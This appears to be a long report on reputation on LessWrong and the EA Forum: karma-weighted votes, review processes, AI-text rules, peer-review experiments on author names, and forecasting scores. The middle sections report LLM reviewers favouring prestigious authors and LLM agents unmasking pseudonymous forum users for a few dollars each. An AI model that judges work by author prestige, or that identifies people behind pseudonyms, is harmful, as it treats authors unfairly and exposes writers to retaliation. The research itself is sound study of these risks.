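Anyone can write a note stating their confidence, and readers can't check it on the spot. The note is more informative once the author has a track record. If an author marks twenty claims as 80% likely and sixteen turn out to be true, readers have reason to trust the author's next 80%. This works only if the number is attached to a specific claim. *Karma Police* contains a theory about popularity, a correlation and an estimate of the money at stake, and its 80% could refer to any of them.

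The notes may be more useful for inviting readers to correct the author. *Karma Police* also calls its analysis mediocre and asks for improvements. A commenter soon found that the program behind the money estimate misinterpreted one of its inputs, and the author agreed to change it.

### Votes that grow with karma

Both forums give some votes more weight than others. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 points from a member with at least 1,000 karma. Members can also hold down the button to cast a strong vote, whose weight grows with their karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* and EA Forum's *Vote strength* give the same scale, shown below.

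| Karma | Strong vote | Karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

On this scale, titotal has enough karma on LessWrong for a strong vote of 6, and the *AI 2027* critique alone earned enough for a strong vote of 4. A pseudonymous writer can therefore gain voting influence with one successful post, though vote strength rises slowly after that.

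But the scale also gives more voting power to members whose past writing was popular, whatever its subject. Suppose five chip engineers join the forum and strongly upvote a colleague's post about AI hardware. Each has fewer than 10 karma, so the post gains 5 points. A member with 25,000 karma, earned over years of writing about productivity and dating, then strongly downvotes it, and the score falls to −5. If each vote counted for one point, the score would be +4.

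The veteran then publishes a reply, and two friends with 5,000 karma each strongly upvote it. Not counting authors' votes for themselves, the reply stands at +16, 21 points above the original post, although five people liked the post and only two liked the reply. Those 16 points also bring the veteran slightly closer to a strong vote worth 11, while the engineers' votes are still worth 1. The veteran and the two friends could do this without knowing anything about chips, because karma earned on any subject counts towards votes on every subject.

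*Please don't vote brigade* objects that the system favours people who were already influential in effective altruism before they joined, since they collect karma far more easily than unknown newcomers. It suggests that a strong vote worth 3 might be acceptable for members with 1,000 karma or more. Another member complained that a successful academic who is too busy to post has much less say than an amateur with free time. Both complaints could be true, since the weights can reward both spare time and a reputation made elsewhere.

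One EA Forum member defended weighted votes, writing that they keep moderation manageable and that voters are usually right when a post's score is below zero. This is one person's impression, and may only mean that the person shares the voters' taste. Veterans also don't always use their full voting power. One LessWrong member with a strong vote of 10 reported casting it on comments much more rarely than a vote of 4, because most comments score between 0 and 10 and the effect felt huge.

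Adding up votes also hides disagreement. *Forum karma overrates some posts* describes a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes, which scores the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes if all votes have equal weight. Both forums have a separate agreement vote on comments that doesn't affect karma, so readers can reward a useful comment that they think is wrong, but they don't always make the distinction. During a 2026 dispute over LessWrong's rules on AI text, one member wrote that people were free to disagree with an unpopular comment but had been very harsh to take away its author's karma.

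Early reactions may also influence later voters. In an informal experiment on LessWrong, the first comment under a post had a medium to large effect on the post's score. The data did not fit the statistical assumptions, so the effect may not be real. If it is, a high score represents fewer independent opinions than there are voters.

### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. A post by someone who isn't an Alignment Forum member can appear on that forum only if a member or moderator promotes it from LessWrong. A moderator described members as closer to a journal's editors than to its authors.

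One researcher with published AI safety papers complained that outsiders who wanted to post on the Alignment Forum could do little except wait and hope. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and said that the membership form looked like an application but moderators did not reply to it. A moderator answered that anyone could ask for a decision on a particular post and get one within a day, though only one or two people a month did. The moderator added that giving reasons for every decision would take two or three full-time staff.

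The researcher also asked whether their own record was good enough for membership. The moderator said it wasn't yet, but conceded that the team might have a blind spot about research on making AI systems transparent, because the team hadn't followed that literature. Goldman's caution about examiners who have already taken a side therefore applies to membership decisions too.

### The yearly review

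LessWrong compares its Annual Review to peer review. Each winter, members look back at posts from the year before the one just ending. They spend about two weeks casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two of these votes to go forward. Members then have about four weeks to write reviews, and any post with at least one review can enter the final vote. In that vote, each member has a limited number of points. A vote of strength v uses v(v + 1)/2 points, so strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. A voter who strongly backs one post therefore has fewer points left for others.

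The counts for recent years are in Pace's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), Raemon's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) and RobertM's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026).

| Year of posts | Published | Nominated | Reviewed | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

The last two figures for reviewed posts exclude those with a vote total of zero or less. LessWrong displays the top 50, or about 1% of the year's posts, as its best. Joe Carlsmith wrote six of the 50 in the review of 2024's posts.

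Karma also affects voting in the reviews. In the first review, only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later, everyone could, but those members' votes counted three times as much. Since the review of 2023's posts, LessWrong has multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote weight. Raemon explained that the old cut-off gave too much power to people with 1,000 karma and too little to those with a longer record of good judgement, but also called karma "a pretty messy indicator".

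The older rule could be very unequal. For 2022's posts, Pace counted 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma, who cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. If their votes were otherwise as strong as everyone else's, tripling them gave about a third of the voters 79% of the influence. This may have mattered less than it sounds, because in the review of 2020's posts, almost the same ten posts came top whether the organisers counted all voters or only those with 1,000 karma. For first place, though, voters as a whole chose a method for estimating Covid risks, while the high-karma voters chose a draft report on when advanced AI would arrive.

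### Does early karma predict later judgement?

Members compared karma with the results of the first LessWrong review, which covered posts from 2018. The correlation was 0.355, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Excluding one post raised it to 0.425. Voters had marked that post down heavily because of its author, although the forum admires Yudkowsky's essay on argument and authority.

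Posts with more karma tended to do better in the review, up to about 150 points. Above that, the relation was hard to see. One member took this as weak evidence that people had upvoted popular posts because they were already popular. Another suggested that it happened instead because members could only vote at full strength until June 2018.

*Karma Police* made a similar comparison for the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which members rated posts from the forum's whole history. It compared the review's top 150 posts with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47. But over half of the 150 weren't among the 371, and it gave all of those missing posts an invented rank of 1,000, so the exact correlation doesn't mean much.

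Betting provides a more practical test. When a post reaches 100 karma, LessWrong automatically opens a market on whether it will make the top 50 in the review. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* counts 364 such posts among 4,244 from 2024, though the official total for the year is slightly higher than 4,244. At most 14% of the 364 could make the top 50. The post recommends betting against posts upvoted out of sympathy, support or amusement, such as obituaries, fundraising appeals and April Fools' jokes.

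High karma is therefore useful for deciding what to read, since it raises a post's chance of reaching the top 50 from about 1% to as much as 14%. It is much less useful for choosing between two popular posts. Even the modest correlations may overstate how well karma predicts review results, because people vote in the review on posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read popular ones. But the LessWrong figure covers only posts that reached the review, which tends to lower the correlation, just as height would predict success less well among professional basketball players than among the general public.

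All these figures compare one vote by a forum's members with another. They measure which posts members rewarded and whether members still valued them later, but not whether the posts were true. If most members share a mistaken belief about AI, a post that defends it well can earn karma in its first week and rank in the top 50 two years later.

The records contain dissent. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", which attacks a research field popular on the forum, reached the top 50 for 2023. "Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria", a correction to one of Yudkowsky's books, finished outside the top 100. The correction may still be entirely right, since members voted on which posts had been most valuable and could easily value a small, true correction less than a large, doubtful theory.

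### Sock puppets and unread arguments

In July 2014 a LessWrong moderator banned a member for downvoting other people's comments in bulk. The person returned under new names and used sock puppets to keep voting, and in late 2016 the site switched off downvotes for a time. At the time, every vote counted the same. Votes are now weighted by karma, and someone would need ten new accounts to match one strong vote from a member with 25,000 karma, so the system that favours veterans also gives some protection against sock puppets.

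It gives less protection against a group of established members. *Ben Stewart's Quick takes* reported that a large voting group had arrived in an EA Forum discussion and downvoted any progressive comments. Stewart later clarified that this meant 30 to 40 points of karma, not 30 to 40 people. Four members with strong votes of 8 to 10 could have that effect, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how many people voted.

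Some outsiders complain instead that nobody reads them. One writer claims to have proved that advanced AI can't remain safe in the long term. The writer's colleague said on the EA Forum that, in a typical encounter, an established alignment researcher had skimmed an overview and judged it to be crankery, mainly because it claimed 100% certainty. The colleague listed biases that might explain this, including a reluctance to hold extreme opinions and a preference for whatever the group already believes. Most of the colleague's own conversations with researchers had never got past the basic premises.

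Gregory Lewis, who had argued for deferring to experts, replied that people who assume they are right can always find reasons why others disagree. Bias could explain why the community neglects the proof if it is a great advance, or why its supporters still believe in it if it is worthless. Experts need a bar for what they examine that is low enough to catch good work but high enough to leave time for other work. Lewis added that complaining about the bar rarely lowers it, and that asking experts for a long commitment before showing them the details makes them more suspicious. He advised the colleague to present the argument itself.

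Another outsider answered that this allows a dysfunctional community to ignore its critics, and that experts should reject an idea only after refuting its details. That standard is unreasonable because reading takes time. If one such proof in a thousand is sound and each takes a day to check, an expert would need nearly three years of daily checking to find it. Lewis's reply explains why experts must dismiss most unfamiliar work unread, but it doesn't show whether they dismiss the right work. The list of rejected posts doesn't show this either, because it leaves out posts that the moderators accepted and nobody read.

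### When writing became cheap

The length and polish of a post used to be some evidence of the effort behind it. A 3,000-word essay might take ten hours to write and twelve minutes to read, so readers could tell that someone thought the subject was worth ten hours. With an LLM, the same person can produce the essay in a minute or two, and it still takes twelve minutes to read. The EA Forum's moderators report seeing many posts that look well made but contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, or none.

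In March 2025, LessWrong set rules to try to restore the missing effort. Established members could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the text and spent at least one minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not include any AI text. Members could also put unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsed section, as long as the post made sense without it.

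Under the policy, an AI agent normally needs a human collaborator who vouches for the text, but it may post alone if it has little-known information and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

Only the author can know how many minutes went into a post, so the rule depended on authors' honesty and on moderators' ability to recognise machine prose. Someone familiar with the submissions commented that recognising it had become a lot harder in the previous month or two, and expected this check to fail within a few more months. A moderator later admitted that the team had enforced the rule fairly consistently against newcomers but very inconsistently against established members.

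LessWrong replaced these rules in 2026. LLM-written text must now go in a block that names the model. A model may suggest changes to a few individual sentences, but if it rewrites several in a row, the result belongs in a block. Authors don't need a block for facts or arguments that a model helped them find if they put them in their own words. A detector automatically rejects posts with too much unmarked machine text, including those by established members. Newcomers still face a near-complete ban.

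The moderators say the purpose is to keep speech on the site as testimony, in the sense of TsviBT's essay. One moderator explained that authors often write that something surprised them or felt wrong. If a model makes up such a remark, it describes an experience nobody had. The moderator thought labelling a whole post as half AI-written would hardly help, since readers wouldn't know which remarks were genuine.

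Several authors objected. One dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in the author's own style, and then edits the result. This author feared having to label several popular posts in a way that readers would take as a sign of slop. The moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was a different matter and that these posts looked fine to them. They offered to check borderline cases before publication to see whether an author could skip the block. This is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend partly on a moderator's impression of the author's prose.

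Another author was two-thirds of the way through a long series written by the same method and was very unhappy about the rule. After rereading the drafts, the author found them "basically useless" for other readers and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. The author mostly blamed the dictation rather than the model, because the dictation had left out too much explanation. Still, the reversal supports the moderators' claim that people are bad at judging whether they stand behind text a model has polished.

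A more fundamental objection was that the blocks discourage people from automating alignment research. Someone who gets a model to produce good work must also persuade readers to read a block they have learned to skip. A moderator answered that models could not yet do such research without an expert, and cited the rejected posts as evidence of what unmarked AI text would bring. The first point depends on what models could do in early 2026, so it may stop being true while the rule is still in force.

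The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. According to the EA Forum (2026), authors who had used it only for research added unnecessary disclosures, while some low-effort AI posts began with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. On 3 July 2026 the moderators stopped relying on authors' disclosures. The Pangram program now scores each post, and the forum adds at most one of three labels, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad bands in case the detector is less accurate than expected or becomes less accurate, and they expect some posts with a little AI text to get no label. Authors can see the label while drafting and can dispute it.

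LessWrong labels individual passages, which shows readers which sentences the author wrote, if the author is honest. The EA Forum labels the whole post. This also works when the author is dishonest, but it doesn't show readers which sentences to doubt. The EA Forum calls its approach "liberal" because labelled posts can stay up and readers decide whether to read them, although moderators make poor ones less visible.

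One EA Forum member objected to judging posts by their wording. This member argued that people can repeat a model's mistaken reasoning in their own words and get no AI label, while someone who has checked every claim and revised the text many times with a model does get one. A member who favoured labels replied that karma could deal with bad research, but that voters can't tell whose words they are reading. This second member wanted to talk with people and found AI prose dull. A detector of machine text can help with that concern, but it can't show whether a post's reasoning is sound.

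Another member, who worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, said they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. After about six years in the community, they felt increasingly alienated by the hostility to AI text.

The labels have not ended the flood of new posts either. A daily reader complained that the page listing all posts showed 15 to 20 new ones a day, mostly from new accounts, and did not display the labels. This reader wanted stricter rules to make it easier to find the real newcomers, whose posts were getting lost. Unknown writers probably suffer most when text is easy to produce, because readers who can no longer judge effort from the prose will look at the author's name instead, and a new pseudonym has no track record. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded to a similar flood by making submissions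 public under their authors' names and requiring a video of an author explaining each one, which makes it hard to submit under a pseudonym.

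## Experiments on hiding, showing and recovering authors' names

Expert reviewers also rely on an author's name, even when they can read the whole paper. Researchers have measured the name's effect by showing it to some reviewers and hiding it from others. Most of these experiments were run at academic journals and conferences, where authors use their legal names, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to pseudonymous writers.

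### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42 citations. Both men also co-wrote the 2022 study. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper, which had never appeared online, so nobody could look it up. The main comparison uses 313 reports by reviewers who agreed to take part before they saw any author's name.

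| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

If two reviewers judge the paper independently, the chance that neither recommends rejection is 12% under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's.

Reviewers also gave Smith's version higher marks on specific questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. The figures were the same in every version, so the name apparently changed how reviewers saw the work itself, although a reviewer who can't check everything may reasonably expect a Nobel laureate's data to be reliable. A reader who judges an argument and then makes a separate allowance for the author's standing will count the name twice if it has already influenced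 the judgment.

Unknown authors may be at less of a disadvantage in practice. Some of the invitations named Inoua from the start, and the reviewers who accepted them were milder than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. With these reviewers, his disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant. Smith kept his advantage. Of the people who answered, 39% agreed to review his paper, compared with 31% for the anonymous one and 29% for Inoua's.

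The study used one paper at one journal, and few pairs of co-authors differ in fame as much as that paper's two did. The study also can't show which reviewers were right about the paper.

### Blind review at conferences

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review, but not in double-blind review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not, so differences in quality between papers can't explain the results.

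Reviewers who could see names were more favourable to papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. For a famous author, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high as with reviewers who couldn't see the name. A paper with a 50% chance of a positive review from reviewers who couldn't see the name would have a 62% chance with those who could. The odds were 1.58 times as high for a top university, which would raise the 50% chance to 61%, and 2.10 times as high for a top company, which would raise it to 68%.

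Names also affected which papers the conference's reviewers chose to read. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names made 22% fewer bids than those who didn't. They also favoured papers from top universities and companies. This complicates the main result, since a reviewer who bid for a paper because of its author may already have been inclined to like it. Forum readers also see a title and a name before deciding whether to open a post.

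In an older experiment, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented authors from invented, obscure institutions. Three editors or reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight, often for serious flaws in method. These rejections are weaker evidence of prestige bias than they appear because, as Tomkins and colleagues point out, reviewers often disagree even when nobody changes the names. When the AI conference NIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, the results implied that a committee choosing again would accept only 38–64% of the same papers.

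Outsiders don't always do worse when reviewers know who they are. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions at a leading economics journal to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors outside academia did better under single-blind review. But an economist outside a university may still work for a central bank, so this is weak evidence about amateurs.

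Hiding names may also help reviewers choose better papers. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examines 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that adopted double-blind review in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Papers that ICLR rejected under single-blind review were cited more than those it rejected under double-blind review, which suggests that the earlier reviewers turned away more good work. But citations also depend partly on authors' fame, and the two groups of papers come from different years.

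*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and reports that newcomers to a conference contributed a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names. The comparison adjusts for each conference's size, age and reputation.

### When the reviewer is an AI

LLMs now review papers too. They suit these experiments because a researcher can show a model the same paper under different names without one reading affecting the next.

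In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five recent models rate 600 ICLR submissions on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model rated every paper once with no author and three times with a short description of an author, ranging from a little-known researcher with few publications to a senior one with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when it was attributed to the senior researcher. The average effect is uncertain, because the study reports it as 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appear to be the same settings.

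Zhao and colleagues also analysed human reviews of more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference hid the authors' names, but reviewers could look up any paper already posted online, though many may not have done so. Ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions whether or not a paper had been posted, but slightly more steeply for posted papers. The difference was at most 0.2 points across the whole range of reputations and mattered mainly for borderline papers. Authors who post early also tend to come from better institutions, so the effect of seeing their names may be even smaller.

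Older models show a similar bias. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 252 papers and found that all nine favoured authors from highly ranked universities and those with long publication records. One model wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Nearly all also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, another older model. It scored authors from less prestigious universities lower on quality. It also recommended rejection about a quarter less often, on average, when shown an author's name and university than when shown neither.

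Authors now also have to decide whether to disclose their use of AI. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers did not penalise papers for disclosing AI assistance, but all penalised papers that disclosed AI had done all the work. If people react the same way, the EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label may do little harm to a post, while "~Entirely AI Written" could do a lot.

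### Famous pseudonyms

LessWrong readers probably treat an essay by Gwern more like a paper with Vernon Smith's name on it than like an anonymous one. Blind review hides an author's legal identity and reputation, but a lasting pseudonym hides only the legal identity. Gwern's essay may therefore get the benefit of the doubt that reviewers gave Smith, even without the backing of a university or prize.

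A new pseudonym puts a writer in a worse position than an anonymous manuscript does. The reviewers who saw no name could imagine that an established economist had written the paper. A forum reader who sees an unfamiliar username with almost no karma knows that the writer has no reputation there, which is closer to Inoua's position. A pseudonym protects newcomers from prejudice against a missing degree, but it doesn't give them the advantage of blind review.

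None of these experiments used forum posts, and the size of their effects probably doesn't carry over to forums. Journal reviewers have to read the paper and give a verdict, while forum readers can leave after a paragraph or wait to see what others think. A forum reputation may also be a better guide than a university's name, since it often comes from earlier posts on the same subject. A forum could run its own experiment by hiding the author's name on a random half of new posts for the first day and comparing the votes, although regular readers would recognise some of the best-known writers.

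### Three rules for news comments

The best evidence on pseudonyms themselves comes from *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, for which Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020) collected more than 45 million reader comments on the *Huffington Post* from a period in which the news site changed its identity rules twice. They distinguish whether a name is durable, meaning its owner can't easily swap it for another, from whether it is connected, meaning it links what its owner writes in one place to the rest of the owner's life.

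| Period | Rule | Durable | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2013 | Any name, easily changed | No | No |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Any name, but new users verify their accounts through Facebook | Yes | No |
| From June 2014 | Comments appear under Facebook names | Yes | Yes |

Moore and colleagues scored the comments for cognitive complexity, which is meant to capture how far a writer gives reasons and considers several sides of a question. A program counts ten kinds of words and converts each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. It adds seven of the z-scores, including those for long words and for words like "because" and "perhaps", and subtracts the other three, those for negations, words of exclusion such as "except", and words of certainty such as "absolutely".

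Comments were most complex in the middle period, under lasting pseudonyms. The researchers checked whether this was only because trolls had left. Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the complexity score rose immediately by 0.24 and then continued to rise slightly. The score fell when the site moved to Facebook names, among the 8,805 people the researchers could follow across that change. For comparison, an earlier study found a difference of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament.

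The measure has little to do with whether a comment is true, so a crank's elaborate theory could score higher than a physicist's reply of "No, that is absolutely wrong." The *Huffington Post* may also have changed how it moderated comments during these years. The move to Facebook changed the audience as well as the names, because the writer's friends and family could now see the comments. Moore and colleagues suspect that people argue less with their opponents in that setting.

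LessWrong and the EA Forum most resemble the middle period, since many members use lasting names that don't connect to the rest of their lives. The deterrent against changing names is different, however. *Huffington Post* users needed a Facebook account, while a LessWrong member who starts again loses all their karma and has to get a first post past the moderators. Forum members are also probably more used to giving reasons than news commenters are, so the naming rule may make less difference. The result is still evidence against the view that people argue better under their legal names.

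### Finding the person behind an account

A lasting pseudonym has these advantages only while no one connects it to the writer's real name, and LLMs have made finding that connection much cheaper. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose 338 users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check the agent's answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each user based on what remained. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

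Two figures summarise the result:

- Precision is the share of guesses that are correct: 226 / (226 + 25) = 90%.
- Recall is the share of all findable people whom the agent identifies: 226 / 338 = 67%.

An agent can raise its precision, and so make fewer false accusations, by guessing only when it is very confident. Its recall then falls, so more people stay hidden.

Older methods needed structured data. In the best-known case, researchers matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on a film website. Lermen and colleagues adapted that method and compared it with LLMs on a second task, which was to find the accounts of 987 people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, the older method found 0.1% of them and the LLMs found 45%. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but would have needed hours for each person.

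People who write more are easier to identify. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who has published essays under one pseudonym for years has left far more clues than most Reddit users.

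Disguising one's style may not help much, because subject matter is revealing too. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave LLMs only the titles and abstracts of new papers, with five possible authors for each. The models narrowed down the authors better than people did, even without clues from style or references, though choosing among five candidates is far easier than searching a whole forum. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from ten papers, but GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of them, because drafts or news reports had been in its training data. They had to alter the titles and abstracts before their experiment could work.

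The 67% figure probably overstates the danger to people who guard their identities. Everyone in the test had publicly linked their account to their real name, so they had little reason to avoid mentioning their job, city or university. A careful pseudonymous writer leaves out or changes such details.

Lermen and colleagues expect their methods to make wrong guesses no more often with real pseudonymous accounts, but precision could still fall. The agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the Hacker News accounts. If it also named the wrong person for 7% of careful writers but identified only 20% of them correctly, about one in four of the names it gave would be wrong.

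Precision falls further when some of the people aren't in the records that the attacker searches. Let π be the share of accounts whose owners are there to be found. If the attacker names the right person for a share T of those accounts and the wrong person for a share F, and names somebody for a share G of the accounts that have no match, then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

If T = 0.40, F = 0.04 and G = 0.05, precision is 91% when every account has a match. When only one in ten does, precision is 45%, so most of the people named are wrong matches. An attacker can avoid this by guessing less often. For one set of Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that LLMs could find about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had one.

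Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent tried to identify 33 people who had discussed their past research. It appeared to get nine right and two wrong, but the researchers had to judge this by hand because there was no list of correct answers.

They did not release their code or prompts. They doubt that AI companies can block this use of their models, because each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) investigates a related risk, that an agent might identify someone during harmless analysis without being asked to.

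### The dispute over Scott Alexander's name

People could find Scott Alexander's surname without an LLM. He blogged at Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names while working as a psychiatrist. In 2020 Cade Metz, a reporter at the *New York Times*, was preparing an article about the blog and told him that the paper would print his full name. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander explains that he objected because he thought patients who could read his daily opinions would have too personal a relationship with him, and because he was afraid of stalkers.

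He deleted the blog in June and replaced it with a protest, which 513,000 people read. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham were early signers of *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, a petition to the paper's editors. The protest delayed the article but drew attention to the name. In *Still Alive*, the post with which he returned in January 2021 on a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, he recalled that trolls had posted his name everywhere they could. He had also lost a five-digit sum in income and left his job so that his colleagues wouldn't be affected.

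Before the *Times* article appeared in February, Scott Alexander had decided to use his full name so that nobody could threaten to reveal it. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) points out that the newspaper printed the name only after he had. The change was less risky for him than for most people, because he had a lucrative contract with the newsletter company Substack and was starting his own practice.

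In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD asked Metz in 2024 how printing Alexander's surname had served the public. Metz replied that Alexander was influential, and that a newspaper should withhold facts about an influential person only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He also said that finding the name had taken him "less than five minutes". Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* agreed that anyone could find the name on Google, but criticised the Times for printing it after recently granting anonymity in roughly similar cases.

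Metz took five minutes to get from the blog to Alexander's surname. Alexander was more worried about people who knew his full name finding the blog. One commenter on the interview observed that this search would probably have taken a patient longer. An article in a major newspaper would have made it easy. Alexander's imperfect secrecy had therefore been useful to him, and LLM agents threaten this kind of secrecy most. Another commenter replied that patients may have a legitimate interest in what their psychiatrist publishes, since they can't easily judge the quality of their treatment.

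Knowing the blogger's surname may have helped his patients, but it did little to help readers judge the blog. They already had more than 1,500 posts under one name, and could check his arguments or compare his predictions with events. His full name mainly let them confirm his medical credential, which has little bearing on what he wrote about AI.

### Who would stop writing

Gwern Branwen accepts that people who write online risk being identified, but thinks the chance to influence future AI models is worth it. In his view, cautious people give up too soon because the threats are immediate and the rewards come later. He says he would pay to have his site included in the models' training data.

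This is a reasonable choice for someone who already has a famous pseudonym and wants to influence AI. It makes less sense for an engineer who could lose a job over a single post, because the engineer would take all the risk and share any benefit from slightly better training data with everyone else.

If pseudonyms stopped working, writers who already use their legal names would lose nothing. Some exposed writers would keep writing, as the owner of the X account Beff Jezos did after reporters identified him. The people most likely to stop writing are employees of AI companies, government officials and anyone whose government punishes dissent. Some of them know things that outsiders can't find out. Deliberate liars might be harder to identify than honest writers, because they can invent a job and a city instead of giving true details that reveal who they are.

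Legal names would add little accountability for arguments and calculations, which readers can already check, and more for accusations and hidden interests. But an employer can punish a true report as easily as a false one, so legal names would discourage both. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* adds that a real name reveals more on social media than it used to elsewhere, because it links to a vast, permanent record of its owner. Someone can therefore be penalized for years over one unpopular post.

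Linking accounts to each other could improve accountability without revealing anyone's legal name. Moderators could use it to catch sockpuppets, but they would need other evidence before banning anyone, because at 90% precision one match in ten would be wrong.

Writers who want to hide could ask a model to remove revealing details and rewrite their posts, but Lermen and colleagues warn that the remaining content may still identify them. LessWrong also requires text rewritten this way to go in a block marked as LLM-written, which many readers skip. The rule helps readers know whose words they are reading, but it also makes it harder for these writers to disguise themselves.

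A trusted moderator could instead confirm an insider's job in private and vouch for it publicly, much like the security wall Goldberg describes. The insider would then depend on the moderator's discretion and on the security of the records. In November 2025 a software bug at OpenReview, which many AI conferences use to manage peer review, exposed names of authors and reviewers that the site was supposed to keep secret.

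## Forecasting records: were the credentialed more often right?

Readers can check whether a writer's forecasts came true without knowing the writer's name or employer. Goldman thought such track records might be a novice's best evidence about whom to believe. Enough AI forecasts can now be checked to compare forecasters with and without credentials, although the two groups have seldom answered the same questions.

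### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it fails to happen. The usual measure, the Brier score, allows for this. If p is the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)².

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing the same.

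When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and reports it can expect a score of (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16. Reporting 100% or 60% instead would raise the expected score to 0.20.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Neither calibration nor a Brier score can be calculated without stated probabilities, and essays about AI often contain none.

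### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, compared people with credentials to people with forecasting track records. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts, most of them on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. Analysts had classified applicants as experts based on their publications and work history. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mainly about geopolitics and economics.

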